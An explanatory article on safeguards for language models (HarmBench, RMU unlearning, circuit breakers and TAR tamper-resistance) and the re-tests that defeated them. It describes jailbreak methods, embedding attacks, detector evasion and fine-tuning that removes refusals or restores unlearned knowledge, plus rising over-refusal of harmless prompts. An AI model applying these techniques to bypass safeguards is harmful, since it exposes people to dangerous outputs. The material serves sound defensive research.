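# Mantas Mazeika, circuit breakers and tamper-resistant safeguards for language models

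## Mazeika's part in the work, and two ways to defeat a safeguard

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write text that helps people do harm. As safeguards, developers train models to decline harmful requests or try to remove dangerous knowledge from them. In 2024 two overlapping groups of researchers proposed ways to make such safeguards harder to defeat. Circuit breakers, published in June, disrupt the internal states that lead a model to produce harmful text. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), published in August, aims to keep a safeguard working after someone retrains an open-weight model, which is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change.

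Mantas Mazeika, a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, led the work on TAR together with Rishub Tamirisa and Bhrugu Bharathi, according to *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024). He was the primary advisor for most of the project and took part in most decisions about the method, experiments and writing. Tamirisa wrote most of the code, and Bharathi implemented most of the attacks used to test TAR.

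Mazeika did not co-write the circuit breakers paper. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists ten other authors, and the version published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, lists the same ten. Six of them also worked on TAR. Mazeika's link to circuit breakers is earlier work that the method uses. While at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, he co-wrote *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark that both later papers used to measure harmful compliance. He also co-wrote *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which showed how to find and alter concepts inside a model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which lists him among more than fifty authors, introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing it. According to the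 Center for AI Safety's *Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026), he joined its staff in 2024 and now sits on the 60-member panel that advises the European AI Office on general-purpose models.

### Weights, representations and fine-tuning

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a few dozen layers, each of which computes new lists from the old ones. It then computes a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

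This calculation uses two kinds of number. The weights are multipliers that stay the same whatever text comes in. Llama-3-8B, a Meta model that both 2024 papers used, has about eight billion of them. The representations are the lists of numbers that pass between the layers, and they change with every input. Each representation is a vector, a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and texts with related meanings tend to have representations in related places.

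Training sets a model's weights. A program runs the model on some text, measures how far off its predictions were (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each round of shifts is called a step. The first training uses a large part of the written internet and takes an enormous number of steps. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, using a new and much smaller dataset. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a chatbot.

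Refusal training is also fine-tuning. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals, or adjust it toward answers that human raters prefer, until it learns to decline such requests. The knowledge behind a harmful answer can remain in the weights. Because the safeguard is only a pattern in those weights, anyone who has them can remove it with more fine-tuning.

### Attacks through the input and attacks through the weights

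A language model can be written as a function f with weights θ that maps an input x to an output f_θ(x). In a jailbreak, the attacker leaves θ unchanged and searches for an x that gets the model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. People write jailbreaks by hand or use programs to find them. Some programs optimize a string that looks like nonsense, and others have a second language model rephrase the request until it works. In a tampering attack, the attacker replaces θ with new weights θ′, usually by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples. The model may then comply with a harmful request even when it is plainly worded.

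Until early 2024 researchers had no common yardstick even for jailbreaks. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. They also found that one unreported choice, how much text the model produces before the grading, could move the results by up to 30%. HarmBench fixed that length and supplied 510 harmful behaviors, from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and copyright violations. Its central measure is the attack success rate. For a behavior y, an attack method produces N test inputs x₁ to x_N, and a classifier c scores each of the model's responses 1 if it exhibits y and 0 if not:

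attack success rate = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

The first large comparison tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses. No attack or defense worked in every case. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

Jailbreaks threaten every model that takes text from strangers, whether its weights are public or not. But a company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter inputs and outputs, and it can patch the model when a new jailbreak appears. Tampering requires access to the weights, which every user of an open-weight model has. An attacker who runs the model on their own hardware can also leave out any filter the developer recommends. The developer cannot repair the damage later because, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, nobody can "unrelease" a model.

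Closed models are exposed to a weaker form of tampering, because some companies let customers fine-tune a model through a paid service. Li and colleagues proposed that the company remove hazardous knowledge after the customer's fine-tuning, just before the model goes into use. Tampering is a particular problem for open-weight models because an attacker can fine-tune a copy after the developer has applied its last safeguard.

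How well a safeguard resists one kind of attack is a poor guide to how well it resists the other. In his talk *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which shares the paper's title, Mazeika (2024) gave the example of Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. Its safeguards were quite robust against attacks through the input, but a couple of steps of fine-tuning removed them, and he thought that someone had done so within a week of the release.

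### Reading and steering representations

Circuit breakers and TAR both draw on the idea that a developer can work directly on a model's representations rather than only correct its outputs. Zou and colleagues divided this work into reading representations and controlling them in their representation engineering paper.

To read a concept such as harmfulness, they ran a model on harmful and harmless instructions, paired the instructions, and subtracted one representation from the other in each pair. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences varied most, which they called the reading vector, v. The dot product R·v scores how strongly the concept is present in any new text with representation R.

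They tested jailbreaks on Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, using 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions to find the direction. The score distinguished held-out harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. They then added two jailbreaks to the instructions, a handwritten one that got past Vicuna's refusals about half the time and an optimized string that nearly always did. Accuracy stayed above 90%. So the jailbreaks stopped the model from refusing even though it still represented the requests as harmful internally.

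Control means changing R while the model runs. The simplest way is to add v to it or subtract v from it. Zou and colleagues had more success with a conditional rule,

R′ = R + sign(R·v) · v

which pushes each representation further toward the side on which it already lies. They tried it on 500 new instructions, half of them harmful. Under the handwritten jailbreak the share of harmful requests that Vicuna refused rose from 65% to 84%, and under the optimized string from 16% to 83%. There was a price: with no attack at all, the share of harmless instructions that the model followed fell from 94% to 88%. The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one model and two ready-made jailbreaks, neither of them designed to hide from the reading vector. An attacker who knows about the vector is a harder test.

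Adding vectors takes extra computation each time the model runs, so in the same paper Zou and colleagues also fine-tuned small add-on matrices with a loss that compares the model's representations with a chosen target. This stores the change in the weights. Circuit breakers later used this kind of training with a different target.

### WMDP and the unlearning method RMU

Unlearning aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that even a successful jailbreak could not extract it, whereas refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and trains the model not to reveal it. To measure progress on unlearning, Li and colleagues wrote the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Guessing scores about 25%.

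The questions are a proxy because a public test of actual weapons knowledge would itself be dangerous. They cover closely related expert knowledge, such as techniques that a weapons project would need. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help, but one with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows. As a check, Li and colleagues held back 122 biosecurity questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. The model they tested scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which supports the proxy at least for biology.

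Their unlearning method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. (The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, an early announcement, still calls it CUT and counts 4,157 questions.) RMU needs a forget set, text on the hazardous subjects, and a retain set, ordinary text on which the model should stay as it was. Before training starts, the program draws a random direction u and keeps it fixed. Let h(t) be the original model's representation of a token t at one chosen layer, and h′(t) the representation in the model under training. The two losses are

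forget loss = average of ‖h′(t) − c·u‖² over tokens in the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖h′(t) − h(t)‖² over tokens in the retain set

and training minimizes the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, where α sets the balance between them. The constant c stretches the random vector. On hazardous text the chosen layer therefore learns to put out a large vector that has nothing to do with the subject, and the later layers cannot make sense of it. On ordinary text the second loss holds everything in place.

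The table gives accuracy in percent before and after RMU. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across 57 general subjects.

| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Scores on hazardous questions fell close to chance, while general knowledge scores dropped by only one or two points on average. However, accuracy dropped sharply on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, though much of that material is introductory and harmless. Li and colleagues had used general encyclopedia text as the retain set because text closer to the hazardous subjects tended to restore the knowledge the model had just lost. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the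 weakness to the method itself, saying that RMU's push does not distinguish between the features it disturbs where harmful and harmless knowledge overlap. Li and colleagues did not try unlearning for chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

Li and colleagues tested whether RMU had removed the knowledge or only made it harder to reach. They trained simple classifiers to find the right answers in the altered model's representations, and these did only slightly better than chance. An automated jailbreak that quickly broke the original Yi-34B produced only gibberish from the altered one after more than seven hours of computing, although they tried it on just two prompts. In both tests, the model's weights stayed fixed. RMU changes only three layers, and Li and colleagues conceded that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They left fine-tuning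 after unlearning out of their threat model, the statement of what an attacker can do and how much effort they can spend, and wrote that the method does not address relearning in open models.

Tamirisa and colleagues later tested whether fine-tuning could undo RMU. On Llama-3-8B, RMU lowered biosecurity accuracy from 70.5% to 31.2%. Fine-tuning attacks reversed most of that drop, bringing accuracy back to 64.9% on average.

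### What researchers believed in mid-2024

When the two 2024 projects began, the outlook for open-weight safeguards was poor. Several papers from 2023 had shown that fine-tuning undoes refusal training, and one of them showed this on GPT-4, a closed model, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that summer that existing refusal and unlearning safeguards broke down after a handful of fine-tuning steps. They added that researchers considered tamper-resistance "very challenging" and that some considered it "intractable".

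Peter Henderson and colleagues had earlier trained a BERT-style model, an older and smaller type that analyzes text but does not write it, to resist learning a harmful task. Others had worked on image classifiers. At the same time as the TAR team, a few groups were developing defenses to preserve chat models' refusals, but Tamirisa and colleagues objected that these had been tested against only small sets of attacks or had held up poorly. In his talk that October, Mazeika said that no method before TAR had protected large language models against a wide range of tampering attacks, and that it was "crazy and surprising" to see one work.

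## Circuit breakers: the method, its results and the first re-test, June and July 2024

In July 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson helped to publish GCG, an automated jailbreak that searches for a nonsense string to add to a request. They later developed circuit breakers at Gray Swan AI, an AI security company that nine of the paper's ten authors list as an affiliation. On the company's website, Zou and colleagues presented the method as a response to the "urgent concerns" that their own attack and the many later jailbreaks had raised. The website's appendix still uses an earlier name for the method, "short circuiting".

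### Disrupting the output instead of blocking the attack

Adversarial training, in which developers train a model against a known jailbreak, protects poorly against other kinds of jailbreak. Mazeika and colleagues had trained a Mistral-7B model against the GCG jailbreak for the HarmBench paper. GCG then succeeded 7.8% of the time, but TAP, a jailbreak in which a second language model rewrites the request, still succeeded 68.7% of the time.

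Zou and colleagues argued that a defense should target the process that produces harmful output, rather than individual attacks. The number of possible attacks is unlimited, but to produce harmful text, the model always has to pass through internal states that represent the harmful content. If training makes those states useless, it should not matter which prompt led to them. The developer then has to cover the kinds of harmful output, which are far fewer than the inputs that might produce them. They added that because a model writes its answer one token at a time, an attacker has to keep control through every step, and each step gives the defense another chance to interrupt.

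The argument depends on the empirical premise that the harmful states are much the same whichever attack leads to them. The experiments on Vicuna gave this some support, since the reading vector still detected the harmfulness of the request under both jailbreaks. But if an attacker can get the same text through different internal states, the defense may never trigger.

### Representation rerouting, step by step

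The training method, representation rerouting (RR), starts with two copies of a model. One stays frozen as a reference. The other receives small add-on matrices, and training changes only these.

Training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains what the model should become unable to write. To build it, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model generate harmful requests and answers in many categories, then removed any that closely resembled HarmBench's standard test requests. The retain set has the same purpose as in RMU. It contains ordinary instructional conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous and, for Llama-3, examples of the model refusing.

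Let r be the frozen copy's representation of a piece of text and r′ the trained copy's representation of the same text. Each collection has its own loss:

rerouting loss = ReLU(cos(r, r′)), where cos(r, r′) = r·r′ / (‖r‖ ‖r′‖)

retain loss = ‖r − r′‖

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero.

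Suppose that representations had only two numbers and that the frozen copy represents a harmful sentence as (3, 4). If the trained copy represents it as (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The loss is also 0.96, and training turns the vector further. If the trained copy gives (−4, 3), the dot product is −12 + 12 = 0, so the loss is zero and training stops turning the vector. Turning it further, to (−3, −4), would make the cosine −1, but ReLU would keep the loss at zero. On a harmless sentence, where the retain loss applies, even the small move from (3, 4) to (4, 3) would give a loss of √2, or about 1.41.

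The two losses add up to a total whose balance shifts during training. At step t out of T,

total loss = α(1 − t/2T) · rerouting loss + α(t/2T) · retain loss

For Llama-3-8B, α was 10 and T was 150. The rerouting loss therefore starts with a weight of almost 10 and the retain loss with a weight of almost zero. The low retain weight does little harm at first because the two copies of the model are still nearly identical. Halfway through, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. The run took 20 minutes on one GPU. The finished model needs no extra computation when it runs.

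RMU aims at one fixed random direction, while rerouting accepts any direction at right angles to the old one, and a space of several thousand dimensions has an enormous number of those. When Zou and colleagues tried RMU's loss on Llama-3, training failed to converge. On Mistral, it let fewer attacks through than rerouting did (2.8% against 7.0% over six attacks), but it made the model a worse chatbot, so rerouting's cosine loss is the better compromise.

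The circuit breaker set also includes harmful answers without the requests that prompted them. A model with good refusal training tends to go into a refusing state when it reads a harmful request, so training on the request and answer together could disrupt the refusal and leave the harmful state intact. Without the request, the model processes the harmful answer much as it would after a jailbreak had bypassed the refusal. On Llama-3, adding these examples cut the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set cut it further, to 0.6%, but also reduced general ability.

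When a model trained with circuit breakers processes harmful text, its representations begin to change at the layers that training targeted. Zou and colleagues gave the opening words of a harmful answer to the original Llama-3 and to a copy trained with circuit breakers. The two models' representations matched at layer 5 but diverged sharply from layer 10 on, before the trained copy had generated any text. It then wrote gibberish. Given a disguised version of a similar opening, the trained copy of Mistral began a harmful answer and then produced meaningless text.

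Circuit breakers obstruct the use of knowledge without removing it from the weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of rerouting on models trained to show a skill only when given a password. With the password, accuracy stayed within 0.04 of the original ceiling, and removing the add-on matrices undid the rerouting.

### Results on attacks left out of training

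Zou and colleagues tested two open-weight chat models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench requests under nine attacks and with no attack. The training had not included any of these attacks. The table gives attack success rates in percent for some of these ten conditions and the average over all ten. The last column shows the Mistral model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained against GCG.

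| Condition | Llama-3-8B, before → after RR | Mistral-7B, before → after RR | Mistral-7B trained against GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4 → 1.2 | 57.8 → 4.9 | 16.5 |
| Second model rephrases the request (PAIR) | 18.7 → 7.5 | 69.5 → 23.3 | 59.9 |
| Optimized nonsense string (GCG) | 44.5 → 2.5 | 88.7 → 11.2 | 7.8 |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 84.9 → 3.3 | 95.0 → 4.9 | 46.9 |
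| Attacker alters the numerical input | 80.4 → 9.6 | 92.1 → 15.7 | 46.3 |
| Average of all ten conditions | 38.1 → 3.8 | 76.7 → 9.8 | 31.7 |

The model trained against GCG resisted that attack better than the model with circuit breakers but did much worse against most other attacks, as expected if the argument for circuit breakers is right. Circuit breakers hardly changed general ability. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, Llama-3 went from 8.05 to 8.00 and Mistral from 7.60 to 7.53, while the model trained against GCG scored 6.00.

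Averaging over attacks understates the risk, however, because a real attacker can choose whichever attack works best. Against Mistral with circuit breakers, PAIR still succeeded nearly a quarter of the time. Mistral was also easy to improve, since without circuit breakers it complied with more than half of the harmful requests even when nobody was attacking it. Zou and colleagues did not train on the attacks, but they chose the training settings by testing them against ready-made attacks from HarmBench's validation set. The published conference version has no error bars.

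They limited their claim to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one answer. The tests did not cover attackers who approach a forbidden subject gradually over several messages.

How well the method works depends on which harms its training covers. Zou and colleagues trained separate Llama-3 models on one category of harm each. Under attack, the model trained only on cybercrime complied with 4.4% of cybercrime requests, but with 51.2% of chemical and biological requests and 80.1% of misinformation requests. Training on a broad category of harmful content generalized much better to other categories, with a highest compliance rate of 20.6%. The method, which they called "attack-agnostic", can therefore generalize from one attack to another and still fail on a kind of harm that the developer forgot to include.

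Circuit breakers made models refuse more harmless requests, and the size of the increase depended on the type of request. On 500 real, non-toxic requests to a chatbot, the refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model, refused 20.6% of the same requests. In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, mikes (2024) reported that Llama-3's refusals rose from 4% to 38.5% on a benchmark of harmless prompts written to sound dangerous. Most people seldom write such prompts, but a nurse asking about overdoses or a computer security student might do so every day.

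### Images, agents and Cygnet

Zou and colleagues also applied rerouting to a model that reads images as well as text. They altered the pixels of pictures to try to make the model comply with 133 harmful requests. It complied with 91.0% without circuit breakers and 14.3% with them. Instructing the original model to refuse unsafe questions helped when the pictures were unaltered but did not help under attack, when it complied with 96.2% of the requests.

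The researchers also tested agents, which are models that act by calling software functions. They wrote 100 requests for harmful actions, such as sending a fraudulent email. When an attacker forced the model to begin its response with a function call, circuit breakers reduced compliance from 82% to 14%. The model's score on a standard test of function calling rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

The best results came from Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. Its average attack success rate was 0.8%, and only the attack on the numerical input ever succeeded, at 7.9%. Cygnet also scored higher than the original model on the general tests. Because it combines several methods, its results don't show how much the circuit breakers contributed.

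### Would a detector do as well?

A rerouted model has to distinguish harmful text from harmless text somewhere in its calculations, or it would scramble its representations of both. This suggests a simpler defense. Developers could leave the representations unchanged, train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognize the harmful ones, and stop the model when the probe detects one.

Zou and colleagues also trained probes on the same data and used them to check every token of the answer. They set the threshold so that the probes would refuse about as many ordinary requests as the rerouted models did. Over five conditions, the average attack success rate on Llama-3 was 32.6% with no added defense, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural-network probe and 3.1% with rerouting. On Mistral the figures were 80.6%, 19.0%, 14.3% and 11.2%. Rerouting had the lowest average on both models,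 but the neural-network probe did better on Mistral against handwritten jailbreaks and against the attack on the numerical input. Much of the benefit seems to come from acting on the model's internal states throughout the answer, which both defenses do.

The comparison may overstate how well the probes work, because the attackers did not know about them. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) shows how much this can matter for JBShield, another defense that detects jailbreaks from internal representations. Standard GCG had a reported attack success rate of 0% against it, but an attack designed to evade the detector reached 53.4%.

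### The July re-test

The software takes each token's first vector, called its embedding, from a fixed table. Someone typing into a chatbot can only produce vectors from that table, but someone running the model on their own computer can feed in any vectors they like, which makes it much easier to search for an input that works. Zou and colleagues had included this attack to represent the worst case, though they called it "an unrealistically strong threat model". Its low success rates of 9.6% on Llama-3 and 15.7% on Mistral were among their most impressive results.

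In July 2024 Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler repeated the attack on the circuit breaker models that Gray Swan had released. They found that the original attack was very sensitive to one of its settings. A better search method and a different starting point raised the success rate to 51.7% on Llama-3 and 57.2% on Mistral, without extra computation. When they also examined several responses per attack instead of one, the rate reached 100% on both models. Examining more responses makes success easier, so the 100% is not strictly comparable with the original figures. But an attacker needs only one usable answer, and the new search method and starting point had already multiplied the success rate several times over.

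The improved attack also broke every other model that Schwinn and Geisler tried, so their result doesn't suggest that circuit breakers are weaker than other defenses. They agreed that the threat is unrealistic for closed models, whose users can send only text, but considered it relevant to open-weight models, where anyone can supply the numerical input directly.

The re-test refutes the claim that circuit breakers hold up under worst-case assumptions. The original figures were low because the attack was weak. The re-test also weakens the argument behind the method, since some inputs still lead a model with circuit breakers to write harmful text. Either the harmful states are more varied than the training covered, or an attacker can reach them without triggering the rerouting.

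Schwinn and Geisler did not re-test the attacks that use ordinary text, and those results matter most for a closed model. Their embedding attack still cast some doubt on those results. GCG pursues the same objective but has to build its input from real tokens, so its low success rate might also have reflected a poor search. That month, mikes had already reported that a text-only attack guided by the model's internal activations broke the Llama-3 version easily. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, then showed that the text results do not hold against a determined attacker, reaching 100% on HarmBench with an adaptive text-only attack. The evidence still supports a narrower finding, that circuit breakers stop most ready-made jailbreaks with little loss of general ability, and did so better than the adversarially trained model available in mid-2024.

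The version that Zou and colleagues published at NeurIPS later that year still gives 9.6% and 15.7% for the embedding attack. It does not mention the re-test or include any test of fine-tuning.

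## Training against tampering: the method, the claim and its correction, August 2024 to February 2025

While developing TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues also tested whether circuit breakers survive fine-tuning, and found that they did not. They took the Llama-3 model with circuit breakers that Zou and colleagues had released and fine-tuned it on a few hundred chats in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The success rate of a fixed set of HarmBench jailbreaks against the model rose from 1.4% to 84.8%.

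During TAR training, the developer repeatedly simulates this kind of attack by fine-tuning the model, then adjusts the starting weights so that the attack fails. In his October talk, Mazeika described this as adversarial training in which the adversary optimizes the model's parameters instead of its inputs.

### The attacker TAR is meant to stop

TAR's threat model assumes an attacker who has the weights and can change them freely, but has limited computing power. The 2024 text gives 1,000 to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning as a reasonable limit. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the original training budget, since they could train their own model without safeguards. They also tested only fine-tuning, although an attacker can change weights in other ways, such as by deleting some of them.

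The defender wants the model to keep a high safety score after the attack and a high capability score before it. Without the capability requirement, the problem would be trivial, because a model with random weights resists every attack but is useless.

### A first safeguard, then simulated attacks

For hazardous knowledge, the first stage is an unlearning method called Random Mapping. Where RMU uses one random direction at one layer, Random Mapping gives every token its own fixed random vector and works on every layer. If h(x) is the model's representation of a piece of hazardous text and r(x) the random vector assigned to it, then

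first-stage loss = average of (1 − |cos(h(x), r(x))|) over the forget set + prediction loss on the retain set

This safeguard is as brittle on its own as the older ones. In the 2024 experiments, the safeguard lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 59.4% on average.

The second stage is a loop. Each round has four steps:

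1. Starting from the current weights θ, the program fine-tunes the model for 64 steps as an attacker would, for example on biology text from the forget set.
2. At several points along the way it measures how well the attacked model does on hazardous text that the simulated attacker has not used. This is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attack is failing.
3. It works out which changes to the weights would lower that loss, and which would keep the model's behavior on ordinary text the same.
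4. It throws the attacked weights away and applies the changes to θ.

In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimize

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, E is the average over the simulated attacks, and the two λs set the relative importance of the two goals. L_retain is the ordinary prediction error on the retain set plus the squared distance between the model's representations and those it had before the second stage.

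In step 4, TAR approximates the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. An exact calculation would have to follow how a small change in θ alters each of the 64 attack steps, which is impractical with eight billion weights. Suppose a model has a single weight, equal to 2, and the attack moves it to 5. TAR measures the slope of the tamper-resistance loss at 5 and applies the correction at 2, as if the attack always added 3. If the slope is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, the weight goes from 2 to 1.95.

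To save computation, the method treats the points along a single 64-step run as separate attacks of increasing length. Training still needed eight large GPUs, while circuit breakers had needed one.

An attack that combined ordinary and hazardous text had broken early versions of TAR, so Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of it to the attacks simulated in training. In the 2024 experiments, this cut biosecurity accuracy after that attack from 63.9% to 24.7%, and the average over all attacks from 50.2% to 31.3%. They took the improvement as proof that developers can patch weaknesses one by one. The result also means TAR's resistance depended on which attacks its designers had thought of before release.

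### Why uncertainty worked and error did not

The obvious tamper-resistance loss is the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed. The attacker tries to reduce the model's prediction error (its cross-entropy, or −log of the probability it gave to the correct next token), so the defender tries to increase it. Henderson and colleagues had done this with their BERT-style model, but on Llama-3 it went wrong in two ways. The error has no upper limit, so pushing it up can make training diverge. Even when Tamirisa and colleagues capped the error, training produced only superficial resistance. The error rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack but was low again later, so a real attacker would only have to keep training.

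They had more success maximizing entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

entropy = −Σ p · log p, summed over all possible next tokens

Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. Llama-3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so its maximum entropy is the natural log of 128,256, or about 11.76. A model that gives every token equal probability also has a prediction error of 11.76 on each token, whatever the right answer is. Rewarding high entropy after each stage of the attack therefore trains the model to keep the attacker's loss flat and high, and training eventually achieved this over all 64 steps. A confidently wrong model has a larger prediction error but low entropy, so the training objective doesn't reward it.

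The plateau in the attacker's loss seemed to extend far beyond the length of the simulated attacks. In one 1,000-step attack on the 2024 model, the loss never fell below 7 and stopped improving after 200 steps. Against LLMU, an older unlearning method, the same attack took fewer than 20 steps to reach the range in which knowledge usually returns. Simulating longer attacks during training also lengthened the plateau. Tamirisa and colleagues took these results to mean that the resistance generalizes.

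For refusals they used a different loss, which rewards the attacked model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

### Results on hazardous knowledge

The figures that now stand come from the corrected version of February 2025. On the biosecurity questions, the undefended Llama-3-8B scored 70.5%. With TAR it scored 28.1% before any attack and 35.2% on average after 26 fine-tuning attacks, while the model treated with RMU returned to 64.9%. Since guessing gives 25%, the share of the lost knowledge that attackers regained is

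share regained = (accuracy after attack − 25) / (undefended accuracy − 25)

This ratio is 10.2/45.5, or about 22%, for TAR and 39.9/45.5, or about 88%, for RMU. In chemistry and cybersecurity, attacks on the TAR models left accuracy at 27.1% and 28.6%, close to chance, but the undefended model had scored only 47.8% and 46.4%, so there was less accuracy to recover.

TAR lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, leaving out the subjects closest to biosecurity, from 67.3% to 54.7%. The model lost about 30% of its margin over random guessing. Developers can give up some tamper-resistance to keep more general knowledge. In the 2024 experiments, cutting the weight on tamper-resistance by three quarters kept MMLU accuracy at 62.5%, but accuracy after attack rose from 31.3% to 40.8%.

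Owners of an open-weight model also want to adapt it for legitimate uses. Tamirisa and colleagues tested this with only one harmless subject, economics. When they fine-tuned the 2024 biosecurity model on economics texts, its score on economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2%, while its biosecurity score stayed at 24.0%.

### Results on refusals

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for three versions of Llama-3-8B. The last column is the average over five fine-tuning attacks, all using the same small set of harmful chats.

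| Safeguard | MT-Bench score (out of 10) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 8.1 | 14.7 | 72.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 8.0 | 1.4 | 84.8 |
| TAR | 6.3 | 31.4 | 63.9 |

After tampering, the TAR model complied with harmful requests 8.6 percentage points less often than the ordinary model, but it still complied with most of them. Before tampering, it complied about twice as often as the ordinary model and was a noticeably worse chatbot. Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that they had not prioritized reducing compliance before tampering, and suggested combining TAR with circuit breakers. A developer using TAR alone would have accepted weaker protection against jailbreaks, which anyone can try, in exchange for slightly better protection against people who fine-tune the model.

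The circuit breaker model ended up more compliant than the model with ordinary refusal training. The test covered only one model and five similar attacks, so it is weak evidence that circuit breakers make tampering easier, but it rules out that they make it much harder.

### The re-test of December 2024

Four months after TAR appeared, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) re-tested the biosecurity models that TAR's developers had released. The team, from Princeton and Google, included Peter Henderson, whose earlier work had inspired TAR. They kept to TAR's threat model and attacked only by fine-tuning.

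Qi and colleagues' simplest test was to rerun three attacks from the TAR paper, using the paper's code, five times each with different random seeds. A random seed is a number that determines the chance elements of fine-tuning, such as the order of the training examples. The paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought accuracy to about 45%. Those results were within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack exceeded 60% accuracy, not far from the undefended model.

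An attacker can try several runs and keep the best one. If each run had a 30% chance of working, at least one of five would work 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). An average over runs, or a single failed run, is therefore a poor measure of how safe the model is.

They made a similar complaint about averaging over attacks. The 2024 TAR paper listed 28 "adversaries", but 20 of them fine-tuned on the same biology dataset with different settings. Two used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. The paper acknowledged that these two attacks succeeded, but they had little effect on the average over all 28.

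#### Hidden knowledge and garbled answers

Even without fine-tuning, the first released model showed some of the knowledge it was supposed to have lost. It scored close to chance on the standard WMDP test, which gives the model a bare question and checks which of the four answer letters it ranks highest. But when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama-3's usual chat format, and had people and another language model pick out the answers from the text the model wrote, its accuracy was above 45%.

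By then the TAR team had themselves found a data contamination problem in the retain set. They announced it on October 14, 2024, in *tamper-resistance* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), the project's code repository, and said they had trained a replacement model. According to Qi and colleagues, the retain set had contained many biology-related examples, so training had protected some of the knowledge it was meant to suppress.

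The replacement model no longer revealed its knowledge in the chat format, but it had trouble with biology in general. When Qi and colleagues asked it 100 harmless questions they had written, such as "What is microbiology?", it often answered with nonsense. They measured this by perplexity, a score calculated with another language model that is higher the less a text resembles normal language. Perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model's answers, 5.0 for the first TAR model's and 16.4 for the replacement's.

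The damage went well beyond biology. The table gives scores in percent; on the last two rows a lower score is better.

| Test | Undefended | First TAR model | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Sorry-Bench, compliance with harmful requests | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
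| HEx-PHI, compliance with harmful requests | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

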